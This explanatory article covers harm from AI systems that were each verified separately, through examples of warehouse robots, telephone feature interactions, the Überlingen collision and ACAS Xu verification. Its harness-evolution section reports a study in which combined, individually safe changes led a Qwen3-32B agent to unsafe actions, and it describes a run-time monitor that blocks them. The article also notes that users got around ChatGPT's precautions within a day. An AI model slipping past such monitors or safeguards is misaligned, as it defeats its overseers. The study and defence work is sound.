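# Harmful joint effects of AI systems that were each verified separately

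## What a safety proof about one AI system covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise written specification. Engineers use it on aircraft controllers and operating-system kernels, and some AI researchers want to extend it to advanced AI. A proof normally covers one system. But AI systems share roads and company accounts, and several that each passed their own check can still do damage together, even if none of them is faulty. Two delivery robots may collide although each came with a proof that it avoids collisions. A dozen purchasing agents may each stay within a spending limit and together empty the account.

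A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. A *local guarantee* is a proof or check that one system meets its own specification. What a local guarantee covers depends on what its makers include in it, and there is a detailed proposal for what they should include when the system is an AI.

### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a family of approaches that would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. It criticizes current practice because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. It cites the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. For systems as dangerous as a nuclear plant, the paper would put the burden of proof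 on the developer.

This kind of guarantee rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and of how the system's outputs change them. Without one, a proof can relate outputs to inputs but not to consequences. For example, proving that a car's software never issues a steering command above a certain angle requires no world model, but proving that the car never hits a pedestrian requires one. The safety specification states, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces the guarantee, which is at best a proof that a small, trusted program can check. Otherwise, it may be an upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification.

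Each component has several levels. World models range from none, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have audited and models with a formal link to the laws of physics. The top level also needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing to proofs short enough for a person to read, and the paper regards only the highest three of eleven levels as strong.

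In the formal definition, a guaranteed-safe system consists of one policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier. The policy is a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. The specification assigns the policy and world model together a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or bounds this number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. Because the definition has only one policy, anything else that acts, including any other AI, belongs to the world model.

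The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the world model, as the paper acknowledges. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the paper calculates that a policy proven safe for n steps will be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. The paper responds to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That seems right, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and the arrival of another AI system can make it false after the proof is finished.

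Dalrymple and colleagues mostly discuss combining verified parts within one system. They suggest splitting the proof for a whole system into smaller obligations on its components. They also describe a hierarchy in which sensors, memory and processors each have a proof, and larger machines build on them. They concede that many AI components have no formal specification. For example, nobody can write down exactly what correct object detection is, although "no collisions" makes sense for a car as a whole. In all these cases one designer chooses the parts to fit each other, but nobody does this for products from two firms that meet in a loading bay.

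The world model in the paper's self-driving example includes the other agents in a traffic scene and models of how they behave. Because people are hard to predict, the paper proposes that the model give a set of possible human behaviours without probabilities, and that the verifier check the specification against every one of them. Another AI system could be included in a proof in the same way. The paper does not separately discuss several verified systems acting at once, though it comes close when it warns that a good safety record for autonomous cars may stop being informative if human drivers grow more aggressive around them. Its definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification. By that standard, a robot whose world model leaves out the other robots never had a full guarantee. But to meet the standard,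 a developer has to know what other developers are going to deploy.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work along these lines in a programme that Dalrymple launched. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show frontier AI doing useful work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations. He no longer saw much value in a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning side, because he expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive anyway.

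Nora Ammann took over as programme director and rewrote the programme's founding document in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the £18m once meant for machine learning has gone to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. According to its main web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it has £59m in funding and is spending £22m on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. ARIA dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. A call for further cybersecurity teams is open. According to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams work in eight-week sprints, and a central red team attacks each verified system.

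Several systems acting at once are a secondary concern of the programme. Dalrymple listed "auditable multi-agent systems" among the things the toolkit should serve. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for joining models of different kinds, with a library of results about composition. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects on distributed autonomous processes and on randomised distributed systems, both now closed. However, the proof certificates that the theory teams are to define establish that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification", which concerns a single controller, as in the 2024 paper. ARIA also writes of "fleets of AI agents", but those agents produce the models and proofs.

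### Properties of parts and of wholes

In formal methods, a *safety property* is a requirement that some kind of bad event never occurs. Any violation can be shown with a finite record, such as the log up to the moment of a crash. "The parcel arrives eventually" is not a safety property, because no finite record can rule out a later arrival. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for the most important requirements on an AI system, whatever their logical form. The examples below are safety properties in the narrow sense.

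An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every state a system reaches, such as "the robot's speed is at most 2 m/s". The usual proof shows that the condition holds at the start and that no step leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails. Invariants are one kind of safety property. Some others concern the order of events, such as "the robot never reverses before sounding its horn", and a single state may not show whether they hold.

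*Composition* means running two or more systems together so that they share an environment, data or resources. A property is *compositional* if the whole must have it whenever every part does. For example, "nothing here drives faster than 2 m/s" is compositional because if it is true of each robot, it is true of the whole group. "Light enough for the goods lift" is not compositional, because two robots that are each under the weight limit can overload the lift together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that safety can also fail to be compositional, in a setting where two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone.

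### From two proofs to a joint guarantee

Suppose system A is proved to meet the specification φA, and system B is proved to meet φB. Suppose also, for now, that each proof holds in every environment.

1. A meets φA in every environment. B, together with everything else in the building, is one such environment. So A meets φA while B runs beside it.
2. By the same argument, B meets φB while A runs beside it.
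3. Both statements are about the same joint run, so every joint run satisfies φA and φB.
4. Let ψ be a wider requirement on the pair. If φA and φB together imply ψ, then the pair meets ψ. If they do not, some conceivable course of events satisfies both specifications and violates ψ, and the two proofs do nothing to exclude it.

Step 4 is about what the proofs guarantee. The pair may still meet ψ for another reason, such as B working only at night, but someone has to establish that reason separately.

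Steps 1 and 2 depend on the words "in every environment". Some proofs do cover every environment, typically those about a system's own outputs, like the limit on steering commands. Proofs about physical outcomes rarely can, since no robot can be guaranteed to avoid an obstacle of unlimited speed. The maker of A proves only that A meets φA in every environment that fits A's world model. Step 1 therefore also needs the premise that B fits A's world model, and step 2 needs the premise that A fits B's. Assume-guarantee reasoning is the method for handling such premises systematically.

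The argument from two sound proofs to a safe pair can fail in two places. If a premise of step 1 or 2 is false, there is a *broken assumption*, meaning that one system makes an assumption in another system's proof false. If the premises hold but the implication in step 4 fails, there can be an *uncovered outcome*, in which every system meets its specification but no specification mentions the harm. A wet floor missing from the world model can also defeat a proof, but that is an ordinary single-system failure because it would happen even with only one robot in the building.

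### Two robots in a warehouse

A hypothetical warehouse illustrates both failures. Robot A drives at 2 m/s. It takes half a second to react to an obstacle, then brakes at 2 m/s² and stops one second later. Its specification requires that it never touch anything while the robot is moving. In its world model, obstacles move at 1 m/s or less, about the pace of a person pushing a cart.

The proof adds up three distances. A travels 1 m while reacting and another 1 m while braking, and an obstacle coming towards it travels at most 1.5 m in the 1.5 seconds this takes. Within the world model, A therefore stops before contact if it reacts to anything that comes within 3.5 m.

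Now robot B, with the same design and the same proof, comes down the aisle from the other end. Both robots react when the gap is 3.5 m. Each needs 2 m to stop, so together they need 4 m. They collide after each has travelled 1.75 m, when each is still moving at 1 m/s. Both have violated their specifications, although neither proof contains a mistake. Each proof assumed that obstacles move at 1 m/s or less, and each robot broke the other's assumption by arriving at 2 m/s.

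Safety proofs commonly assume a limit on how fast obstacles can move. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves "passive safety", which means that the robot is at rest if a collision happens, assuming a known upper bound on the obstacles' speed. It also proves a stronger guarantee, "passive friendly safety", which also assumes that the obstacle's braking ability and reaction time are known.

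Two robots can together block a corridor even if each is proved to meet its own specification. Suppose the corridor is 3 m wide and leads to a fire exit, and each robot's specification allows it to fill at most half the width, 1.5 m. A robot can keep to this limit in any environment because it depends only on the robot's own size and position. The building's owner also needs a clear passage of at least 0.9 m at all times, but left that requirement out of both specifications because one robot alone always leaves at least 1.5 m free.

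The two robots stop next to each other to unload. Each takes up 1.5 m of the corridor's width, so together they block it. Both specifications hold, and no assumption has failed. In step 4's terms, φA and φB guarantee only that the robots' combined width is at most 3 m, but ψ requires it to be at most 2.1 m.

Whether a mishap is a broken assumption or an uncovered outcome depends on what the makers wrote down. Suppose A's specification had required the clear passage of 0.9 m. A fills 1.5 m itself, so its proof would have had to assume that everything else in the corridor takes up at most 0.6 m. B, at 1.5 m, would then have broken that assumption. The corridor would be blocked in the same way, but A's own record would now show a violated specification.

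Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check during operation whether the world model still fits, and that hand control to a backup if it does not. A monitor on robot A could detect an obstacle moving at 2 m/s, though perhaps too late for the robot to stop. In the corridor, under the original specifications, the monitor would find no mismatch with the world model.

### Copies of one system

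Adding a second copy of a verified system requires new analysis, even though the code and the proof are the same. The proof covers one robot in environments that fit its world model, and the second robot is part of the first one's environment. The four steps apply unchanged if B is replaced with a second copy of A. The robots in the aisle were copies of one product, which drives at 2 m/s and has a world model that rules out anything else driving at that speed. Verifying a single robot would not reveal this problem, because the verification does not include a second copy.

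A specification also applies separately to each copy of a system. "This robot fills at most 1.5 m" refers to whichever robot has the specification, so two copies in the same corridor may each fill up to 1.5 m of it.

Copies are in one respect worse than a mixed group, because they tend to do the same thing at the same time. Two robots with the same map and route planner will favour the same corridor. This tendency can greatly affect safety estimates. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the standard calculation for redundant components, in which two components that each fail at most once in a thousand uses will both fail together at most once in a million, if the failures are independent. Two copies with a common flaw may fail on the same input, so they can fail together as often as once in a thousand uses.

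An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, with its own context and task. A developer can test one instance alone a thousand times and find no fault, but those tests don't cover how a thousand instances might interfere with one another when they work at the same time in a shared environment.

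## Telephone features that worked alone and failed together

Long before anyone built AI agents, telephone engineers dealt with software that passed its tests alone and misbehaved in combination. In 1965 the Bell System, then the dominant American telephone company, put its first major electronic exchange, the No. 1 ESS, into service. A stored program controlled it, so engineers could add a service by writing software. The new services included call waiting, call forwarding, three-way calling and speed calling, according to *1A Voice Storage System* (1982), a Bell Labs paper. Another Bell Labs paper, *Stored Program Controlled Network* (1982), reports that this exchange and its successor served nearly half of the Bell System's lines by 1982.

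Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, describes a telephone system as B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on, where B is the basic service and each F is a *feature*, an addition that customers can often choose and switch on or off. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature interaction*, a review of the field, report that different developers usually wrote the features at different times and tested each one in isolation or with one particular service.

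A *feature interaction* occurs when the presence of one feature changes how another behaves. Zave, who worked on the problem at AT&T, blames it for runaway complexity, bugs, late projects and annoyed customers. Researchers held the first international workshop on the subject in St Petersburg, Florida, in December 1992, and others followed at regular intervals. The proceedings of the first workshop include *The Application of Constraint Satisfaction to Feature Interactions* (Muller, Magill and Smith, 1992).

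### Three failures, call by call

Suppose a subscriber has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. When a second call arrives during a conversation, call waiting plays a tone and lets the subscriber put the first caller on hold and answer. Call forwarding on busy sends the second call to another number. The exchange cannot both keep the call on this line and send it elsewhere, so one of the features fails. In the terms used for the warehouse robots, this is a broken assumption, because the case for each feature relied on the assumption that no other feature would handle a call to a busy line.

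In the next example, caller A subscribes to originating call screening, which blocks calls from A's phone to listed numbers, including C's. B forwards calls to C when B's line is busy.

1. A dials B. B is not on A's list, so the screening feature lets the call through.
2. B's line is busy, so B's forwarding feature sends the call to C.
3. C answers, and A is talking to the person whom the screening feature was meant to block.

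If the exchange refuses to forward the call, B's feature fails instead. Calder and colleagues consider such cases very hard to detect, because the features may act at different stages of a call and in different places.

The type of failure here depends on exactly how screening is specified. Hay and Atlee (2000), in *Composing Features and Resolving Interactions*, write it as a rule that applies as soon as the caller has dialled. If the dialled number is on the list, the exchange ends the call. A dialled B, not C, so the screening feature met this specification, which doesn't cover A's conversation with C. If the specification had been "A is never connected to C", B's forwarding would have broken the assumption that a call ends at the number the caller dialled.

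Zave's "Call ASAP" example involves a single feature running twice. The feature connects its subscriber to a chosen person as soon as both are free. It first checks that the other person's phone is idle, then checks the subscriber's. It then rings the subscriber, rings the other person, and connects the two. If any step fails, it sets a timer and tries again soon. In the example, Alice and Bob each activate Call ASAP to reach the other while Alice is on the phone, and Alice then hangs up.

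1. Alice's copy finds both phones idle. At about the same moment, so does Bob's copy.
2. Alice's copy rings Alice, and Bob's copy rings Bob. Both phones are now in use.
3. Alice's copy tries to ring Bob and fails. Bob's copy tries to ring Alice and fails.
4. Both copies give up and set their timers. The phones go idle, the timers run out at about the same time, and the copies return to the first step.

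One copy running alone would soon have Alice and Bob talking. When two copies run, Alice and Bob may never connect, even though both phones are idle between attempts and both copies follow their instructions exactly. Like the parcel's eventual arrival, "Alice and Bob eventually talk" is not a safety property in the narrow sense. Timers of random length would probably get the copies out of sync. Identical AI instances can also synchronize in this way.

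### The formal definition

Calder and colleagues define feature interaction in a way that matches the two-proof argument for robots A and B. In their definition, F1 ⊨ φ1 means that feature F1 satisfies property φ1, and F1 ⊕ F2 means the two features combined on one telephone service. If F1 ⊨ φ1 and F2 ⊨ φ2, the features interact when F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ φ1 ∧ φ2 is false, meaning that the combination violates at least one of the two properties.

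A property proved of the basic telephone service often fails when a feature is added, because the feature changes the service itself. This doesn't happen with robots whose proofs hold in every environment. On a plain telephone, for example, anyone who calls a busy line hears the busy tone, but that is no longer true once the person being called has call waiting. Logicians call this *non-monotonic*, meaning that adding something can make an earlier conclusion false. Calder and colleagues regard the discovery that telephone features behave this way as one of the main things the field learned from formal methods.

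Their definition covers only the properties of the individual features. If φ1 and φ2 both hold, the features do not interact, whatever else happens on the line. In *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues use a broader definition, in which φ can also include requirements on the combination. Under this definition, a set of features interacts if the combination violates φ and no smaller group within the set already interacts.

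One example comes from e-mail. A computer receives an encrypted message and automatically forwards it to a third computer. The forwarding computer lacks the third computer's encryption key, so it sends the message as plain text. Encryption and forwarding each work alone, but together they violate the requirement that a message which arrives encrypted must also leave encrypted.

### How the number of cases grows

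A system with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. Some interactions need three or more features, so larger groups must be checked too, which brings the total number of groups of two or more to 2ⁿ − n − 1. Eight features give 28 pairs and 247 groups, while twenty give 190 pairs and more than a million groups.

Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight common features, including call waiting, three-way calling and the emergency number 911. Of the 28 pairs, 20 had specified interactions, and some had more than one, for a total of 37. The industry had already documented these interactions, so the count shows how much coordination the features needed but is weak evidence of how often calls went wrong.

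Many of the features had to share a few signals. A brief press on the phone's hook, known as a "flash", could bring up a dial tone, add the new person to the call, switch to the caller on hold or drop the last person added. The exchange usually avoided the ambiguity by switching one feature off while another was active, and subscribers had to learn which one was off.

Apel and colleagues expect most software to have far fewer interactions than the formula allows, since otherwise nobody could build software out of features. Some researchers therefore check only pairs, which is feasible but can miss an interaction that needs three features. Checking only pairs of different features also misses the interaction between Call ASAP and a copy of itself. Including pairs of identical features raises the total for eight features from 28 to 36.

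### What engineers tried

Many researchers tried to find interactions before release. Because analyzing every combination thoroughly takes too much work, they often began with *filtering*, a quick first pass that discards combinations unlikely to interact. They then examined the rest by hand or with tools such as model checkers, programs that search a system's possible states for violations.

The evidence for these methods was limited. Of the 18 software-engineering techniques that Calder and colleagues tabulate, only four had results at industrial scale. The reviewers found formal methods promising but did not yet see "any clear advances" in solving the problem. Few of the formal approaches could check every case, and most studies tested interactions researchers already knew about. One exception applied the model checker SPIN to parts of a commercial product, Lucent's PathStar access server.

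Contests were a better test of whether the tools could find something new. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) describes a 1998 contest in which six entrants analysed ten features and then had about two weeks to deal with two more. Calder and colleagues report that entrants in two such contests found unexpected interactions. However, interactions can still be hard to fix once they are found. Hay and Atlee point out that developers often cannot redesign features that customers already use, and that writing a special rule for each combination becomes impossible with hundreds of features.

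A second approach builds coordination into the system's structure. Zave illustrates it with "busy treatments", features that respond to a busy line by forwarding the call, taking a message or trying again later. Each treatment has an action, a condition under which it applies, and a priority. When several apply, the system carries out only the highest-priority one, so developers can add a treatment without editing the old ones. Without the priority rule, adding treatment B2 with condition E2 would require changing the condition of B1 from "E1" to "E1 and not E2", and every later addition would require more such edits.

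Zave and Michael Jackson developed Distributed Feature Composition (DFC) on this principle of separate features and general rules for combining them. DFC arranges features in a chain. Each feature receives a message about the call, may act on it, and may pass it on, so its place in the chain affects what it can respond to. AT&T's *Distributed Feature Composition* reports that a team using DFC delivered eleven advanced features in two months for the customer trial of CallVantage, an internet telephone service that went on to serve 100,000 customers. AT&T later built its internal teleconferencing service with DFC, and an industry standard for internet telephony software incorporated the design.

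This is better evidence than most of the detection research produced, because paying customers used the system. However, it comes from the company that built the system and doesn't include a count of the interactions prevented. Hay and Atlee add that a feature in a chain can miss an event because an earlier feature did not pass it on, and that no architecture of this kind can stop features from violating each other's constraints. Someone also has to control the chain, and while AT&T could decide the order of its own features, no single company decides the order in which rival firms' products respond to an event.

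That limitation is one argument for resolving interactions during the call. In some designs, a central program called a *feature manager* watches the messages and intervenes. Dave Marples and Evan Magill built one that assumed an interaction whenever more than one feature tried to handle the same event. It tried the possible responses, undid them, and chose one by a fixed order of precedence. Other designs let the features negotiate through software agents. Calder and colleagues argue that when competing firms keep the details of their services secret, only run-time methods that don't need those details will work across firms.

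Calder and colleagues found few such methods in use. Mitel's MediaPath was a commercial product with a negotiation scheme, but most of the others stayed in laboratories. A program with little information about the features has trouble choosing a good compromise, so many designs ended the call. They think this may be a reasonable choice, since a lost call at worst annoys the people on the line. Pilots who receive conflicting safety advice have no similarly harmless option.

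The reviewers looked back over a decade of work and concluded that "the problem is still unresolved", although researchers had come to understand it much better. They also suspected that companies used some of the methods without publishing the results.

### Interactions that people want

Zave objects to the common assumption in the research that every interaction is a fault. When a high-priority busy treatment stops a low-priority one from acting, the low-priority feature no longer does what its own description requires. This meets the formal definition of an interaction, but the designers intended it.

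Whether an interaction is harmful can also depend on facts outside the telephone system. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. A call to Alice should end at Carol's phone if Alice is on holiday and Bob, her secretary, is sitting at Carol's desk. It should not if Bob is on holiday, Alice is borrowing his office and Carol is Bob's secretary. The settings are identical in both cases, so a checker cannot determine which behaviour is right by analysing the features alone. Someone has to state what the combination is supposed to do. Apel and colleagues likewise insist that feature interactions make little sense without a specification.

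### Safe changes to an AI agent that become unsafe together

An AI agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the ordinary software around the model that gives it context and carries out its actions. The harness holds a memory, instructions, reusable procedures ("skills") and tools. In some recent systems these parts change automatically as the agent gains experience, and developers have proposed ways to check a change before the system keeps it. Such a harness grows by separate additions to a shared service, much as the telephone network did.

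*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) studied whether changes that are safe alone can be unsafe together. In its introductory example, a rule lets an authorised group use the listed bank accounts. A change to the instructions adds Bob to the group, and a change to the memory adds a bank account. Bob can use that account only after both changes. The rule still holds, so the outcome is a failure only if the owner did not want Bob to have access, and a checker would need that wish in writing to detect the failure.

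The team used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, in simulated environments from three safety benchmarks. They generated the harness changes with published methods for improving agents and included no deliberately malicious ones. For each request and each pair of changes to different parts of the harness, they ran the agent with neither change, with each change alone, and with both. A pair was eligible only if the agent acted safely in every run without the combination and could still do its task with each change alone. The team counted a failure when the run with both changes contained a violation absent from the others, and they inspected the agent's actions to confirm that the combination had caused it.

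They found 43 failures. In AgentDojo's simulated bank, 22 of 157 eligible pairs failed (14%). In Agent-SafetyBench, 2 of 11 pairs failed. In Agent Security Bench, which covers ten professional roles, 19 of 1,243 failed (1.5%).

These figures show that such failures occur, but they are a poor estimate of how often. All the AgentDojo requests were variants of one refund calculation, and every pair included the same new tool, so the 22 failures are far from independent. Eleven pairs are also too few to give a useful rate. Zhang and colleagues say they are not estimating a rate for deployed systems, and stronger models might behave differently.

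Checking every pair would still have missed some failures. The team also tested groups of three changes. They ran all eight combinations of each group and kept only the groups in which every smaller combination was safe. With all three changes active, 15 of 138 such groups failed in AgentDojo and 3 of 578 failed in Agent Security Bench.

The number of combinations grows more slowly here than with telephone features, because Zhang and colleagues count at most one item from each part of the harness. If memory, instructions and tools each have n items, there are 3n² pairs and n³ triples. With ten items in each, there are 1,300 combinations, and one new item adds 120. The true number is larger, since two memories can also interact, as other researchers had already found.

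To avoid checking them all, the team built a run-time monitor around a *hypergraph*, a graph in which one link can join any number of items instead of only two. Here each link marks a group of harness items that have acted together or plausibly could.

1. When the harness changes, the software looks at existing links near the changed item and proposes new ones. A smaller language model discards the implausible proposals.
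2. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which items are active in the current decision.
3. Once every item in a linked group is active, a safety checker examines the agent's next action before it takes effect, and the monitor blocks the action if it is unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues compared the monitor with a checker that examines every action and with two published methods, SHE and HarnessLens, that validate changes to a harness in advance. The table gives the number of failures that remained.

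| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | No protection | SHE | HarnessLens | Hypergraph monitor | Every action checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The monitor called the safety checker for 20% to 34% of actions, depending on the benchmark, and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action added 80 to 140 seconds per task. The agent completed about as many tasks with either method. A narrower search for possible links left four failures in AgentDojo instead of two. A wider search still left two and raised the share of actions checked to 48%.

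The design combines filtering with run-time resolution, and blocking an action is its equivalent of ending the call. The safety checker used the benchmark's own criterion for failure, so the results mainly measure how well the hypergraph selects the moments to check. Few real deployments would have that advantage. A company using the monitor on its own agents would have to write the criterion itself, including for combinations of changes that nobody had yet thought of.

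## Collision avoidance in aircraft whose parts were verified separately

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, after two safeguards gave the Tupolev's crew opposite instructions. All 71 people on both aircraft died. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the last minutes from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

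### The Überlingen collision

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses signals from other aircraft's transponders to predict collisions. At high altitude, it warns the crew of nearby traffic about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach, and at about 35 seconds before, it issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken command to climb or descend. The two aircraft's units coordinate, so if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend". TCAS works independently of air traffic control, and in 2002 controllers learned of an advisory only if a pilot reported it by radio.

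The aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and a single air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The times below are in UTC.

1. At 21:34:42, TCAS warned both crews of traffic.
2. At 21:34:49, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. They started down as he finished speaking.
3. At 21:34:56, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing, which was about 50 feet lower, to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed.
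4. A copilot in the Tupolev pointed out the command to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. At 21:35:03 the controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending.
5. At 21:35:19, the Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" by radio. The controller did not notice the message, part of which coincided with a call on another frequency.
6. At 21:35:32, the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

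Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, confirmed that TCAS had worked as designed and that its first commands would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed them. The controller's instruction, though late, would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened.

The controller's plan depended on the Boeing staying level, and the TCAS command to the Boeing depended on the Tupolev climbing, but neither happened. Telephone engineers would call this a feature interaction, although here it occurred through the decisions of two crews.

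The controller had made mistakes before TCAS became involved. BFU calculated that, to keep the required separation, he had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev to descend, but he did so a minute later. He was busy with a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, which he handled from a second workstation on a different frequency. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus.

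The investigators saw no reason to doubt the controller's competence in general, but they criticised his organisation at length. Its managers had for years tolerated one of the two night controllers resting while the other handled all the traffic. Technicians changing the computer systems that night had also disabled the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres and, without his knowledge, the visual conflict alert on his screen. The backup telephone system had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. An audible alert went off in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen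 collision avoids criticism*.

### A priority rule and a software change

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule for choosing between the instructions. Their aircraft's flight manual described correctly following air traffic control's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. In its guide, the TCAS manufacturer called the system a "backup" to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow the system's advisories. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but the warning was in an annex mostly about technical specifications. Another ICAO document left pilots free to use their own judgement.

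Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. Like the priorities that Zave gave to busy treatments, this rule decides in advance which of two conflicting responses takes priority. The coordinated commands assume that both crews will obey, and the rule makes this more likely because each crew can expect the other to do so.

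A controller needs to know when a pilot is following a TCAS advisory. ICAO already told controllers not to alter an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but at Überlingen the Boeing's crew reported its manoeuvre 23 seconds after the advisory, and the controller did not notice the report. The investigators therefore recommended that aircraft send advisories to the ground automatically.

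A software change addressed the case in which one crew disobeys TCAS. The version on both aircraft could already issue a *reversal*, which switches a crew's command from "descend" to "climb" or vice versa. Its designers had set strict conditions for reversals, because frequent ones would undermine pilots' trust. For example, the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and at least four seconds had to remain before the calculated collision. The two descending aircraft never met all the conditions.

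Engineers had developed a modification to TCAS called CP 112 before the accident. When Eurocontrol simulated the encounter with CP 112 in place, TCAS issued a reversal, which would have produced enough separation if the Boeing's crew had obeyed. CP 112 makes the system less dependent on the Tupolev's crew but more dependent on the Boeing's, who would have had to switch from descending to climbing within seconds.

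### The 45 networks of ACAS Xu

Work on ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, produced what became the standard test case for neural-network verification. Its designers computed the alerting rules by optimisation over a probabilistic model of encounters instead of writing them by hand. The variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, issues turns rather than climbs and descents. Its rules originally filled a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concern that the table was too large for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers trained neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 MB.

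The system takes seven inputs about its own aircraft (the "ownship") and one other aircraft (the "intruder"):

- the distance between them;
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading;
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the ownship's;
- the ownship's speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- τ, the time until the two are no longer safely separated in height;
- the previous advisory.

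It chooses among five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no action, "weak left" and "weak right" are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" are turns at 3 degrees per second. Each network gives every advisory a score, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

The system uses the last two inputs, the previous advisory and τ, to choose a network. There are five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ, from 0 to 100 seconds, so there are 45 networks, one for each combination. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 artificial neurons in six hidden layers. Its advisory then helps determine which network the system uses for the next decision. When both aircraft stay at the same altitude, τ remains 0 and the system uses only five of the networks.

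### What the 2017 proofs covered

The neurons in these networks are *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed set of active neurons, the network is a linear function, which standard methods can analyse easily. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns of activity, far too many to check one by one.

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues built, searches for an input that would make a neural network violate a given property. If the search shows that no such input exists, the network has the property. Reluplex starts without setting each neuron to active or inactive. It allows temporary mismatches between the neurons' inputs and outputs, then repairs them. It splits the problem into an "active" and an "inactive" case only for neurons that need repeated repair. Often, after it had split on about a tenth of the neurons,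 the rest needed no splitting.

The team tested ten properties. Two of them concerned an intruder directly ahead, and in that situation none of the 42 networks tested ever output "clear of conflict". Another property, which concerned a single network, also held. That network advises "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. In all, six properties held in every network tested, and a seventh held in 41 of 45, while the check did not finish in time for the other four.

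The remaining three properties had mixed results. One search ran out of time. Another found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, a fault the team planned to correct by retraining. The last property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed in 35 networks. The team judged this acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advisory. All the results also carry a small risk of numerical error because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic.

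Despite these limits, the work was a large advance. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which concerns networks of the kind often used on images, cites the ACAS Xu result as a sign that the technique could verify real-world networks. But the technique verifies a relation between one network's inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues left for later work the question of whether aircraft that follow the advisories avoid each other.

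### Checking the networks together with the aircraft

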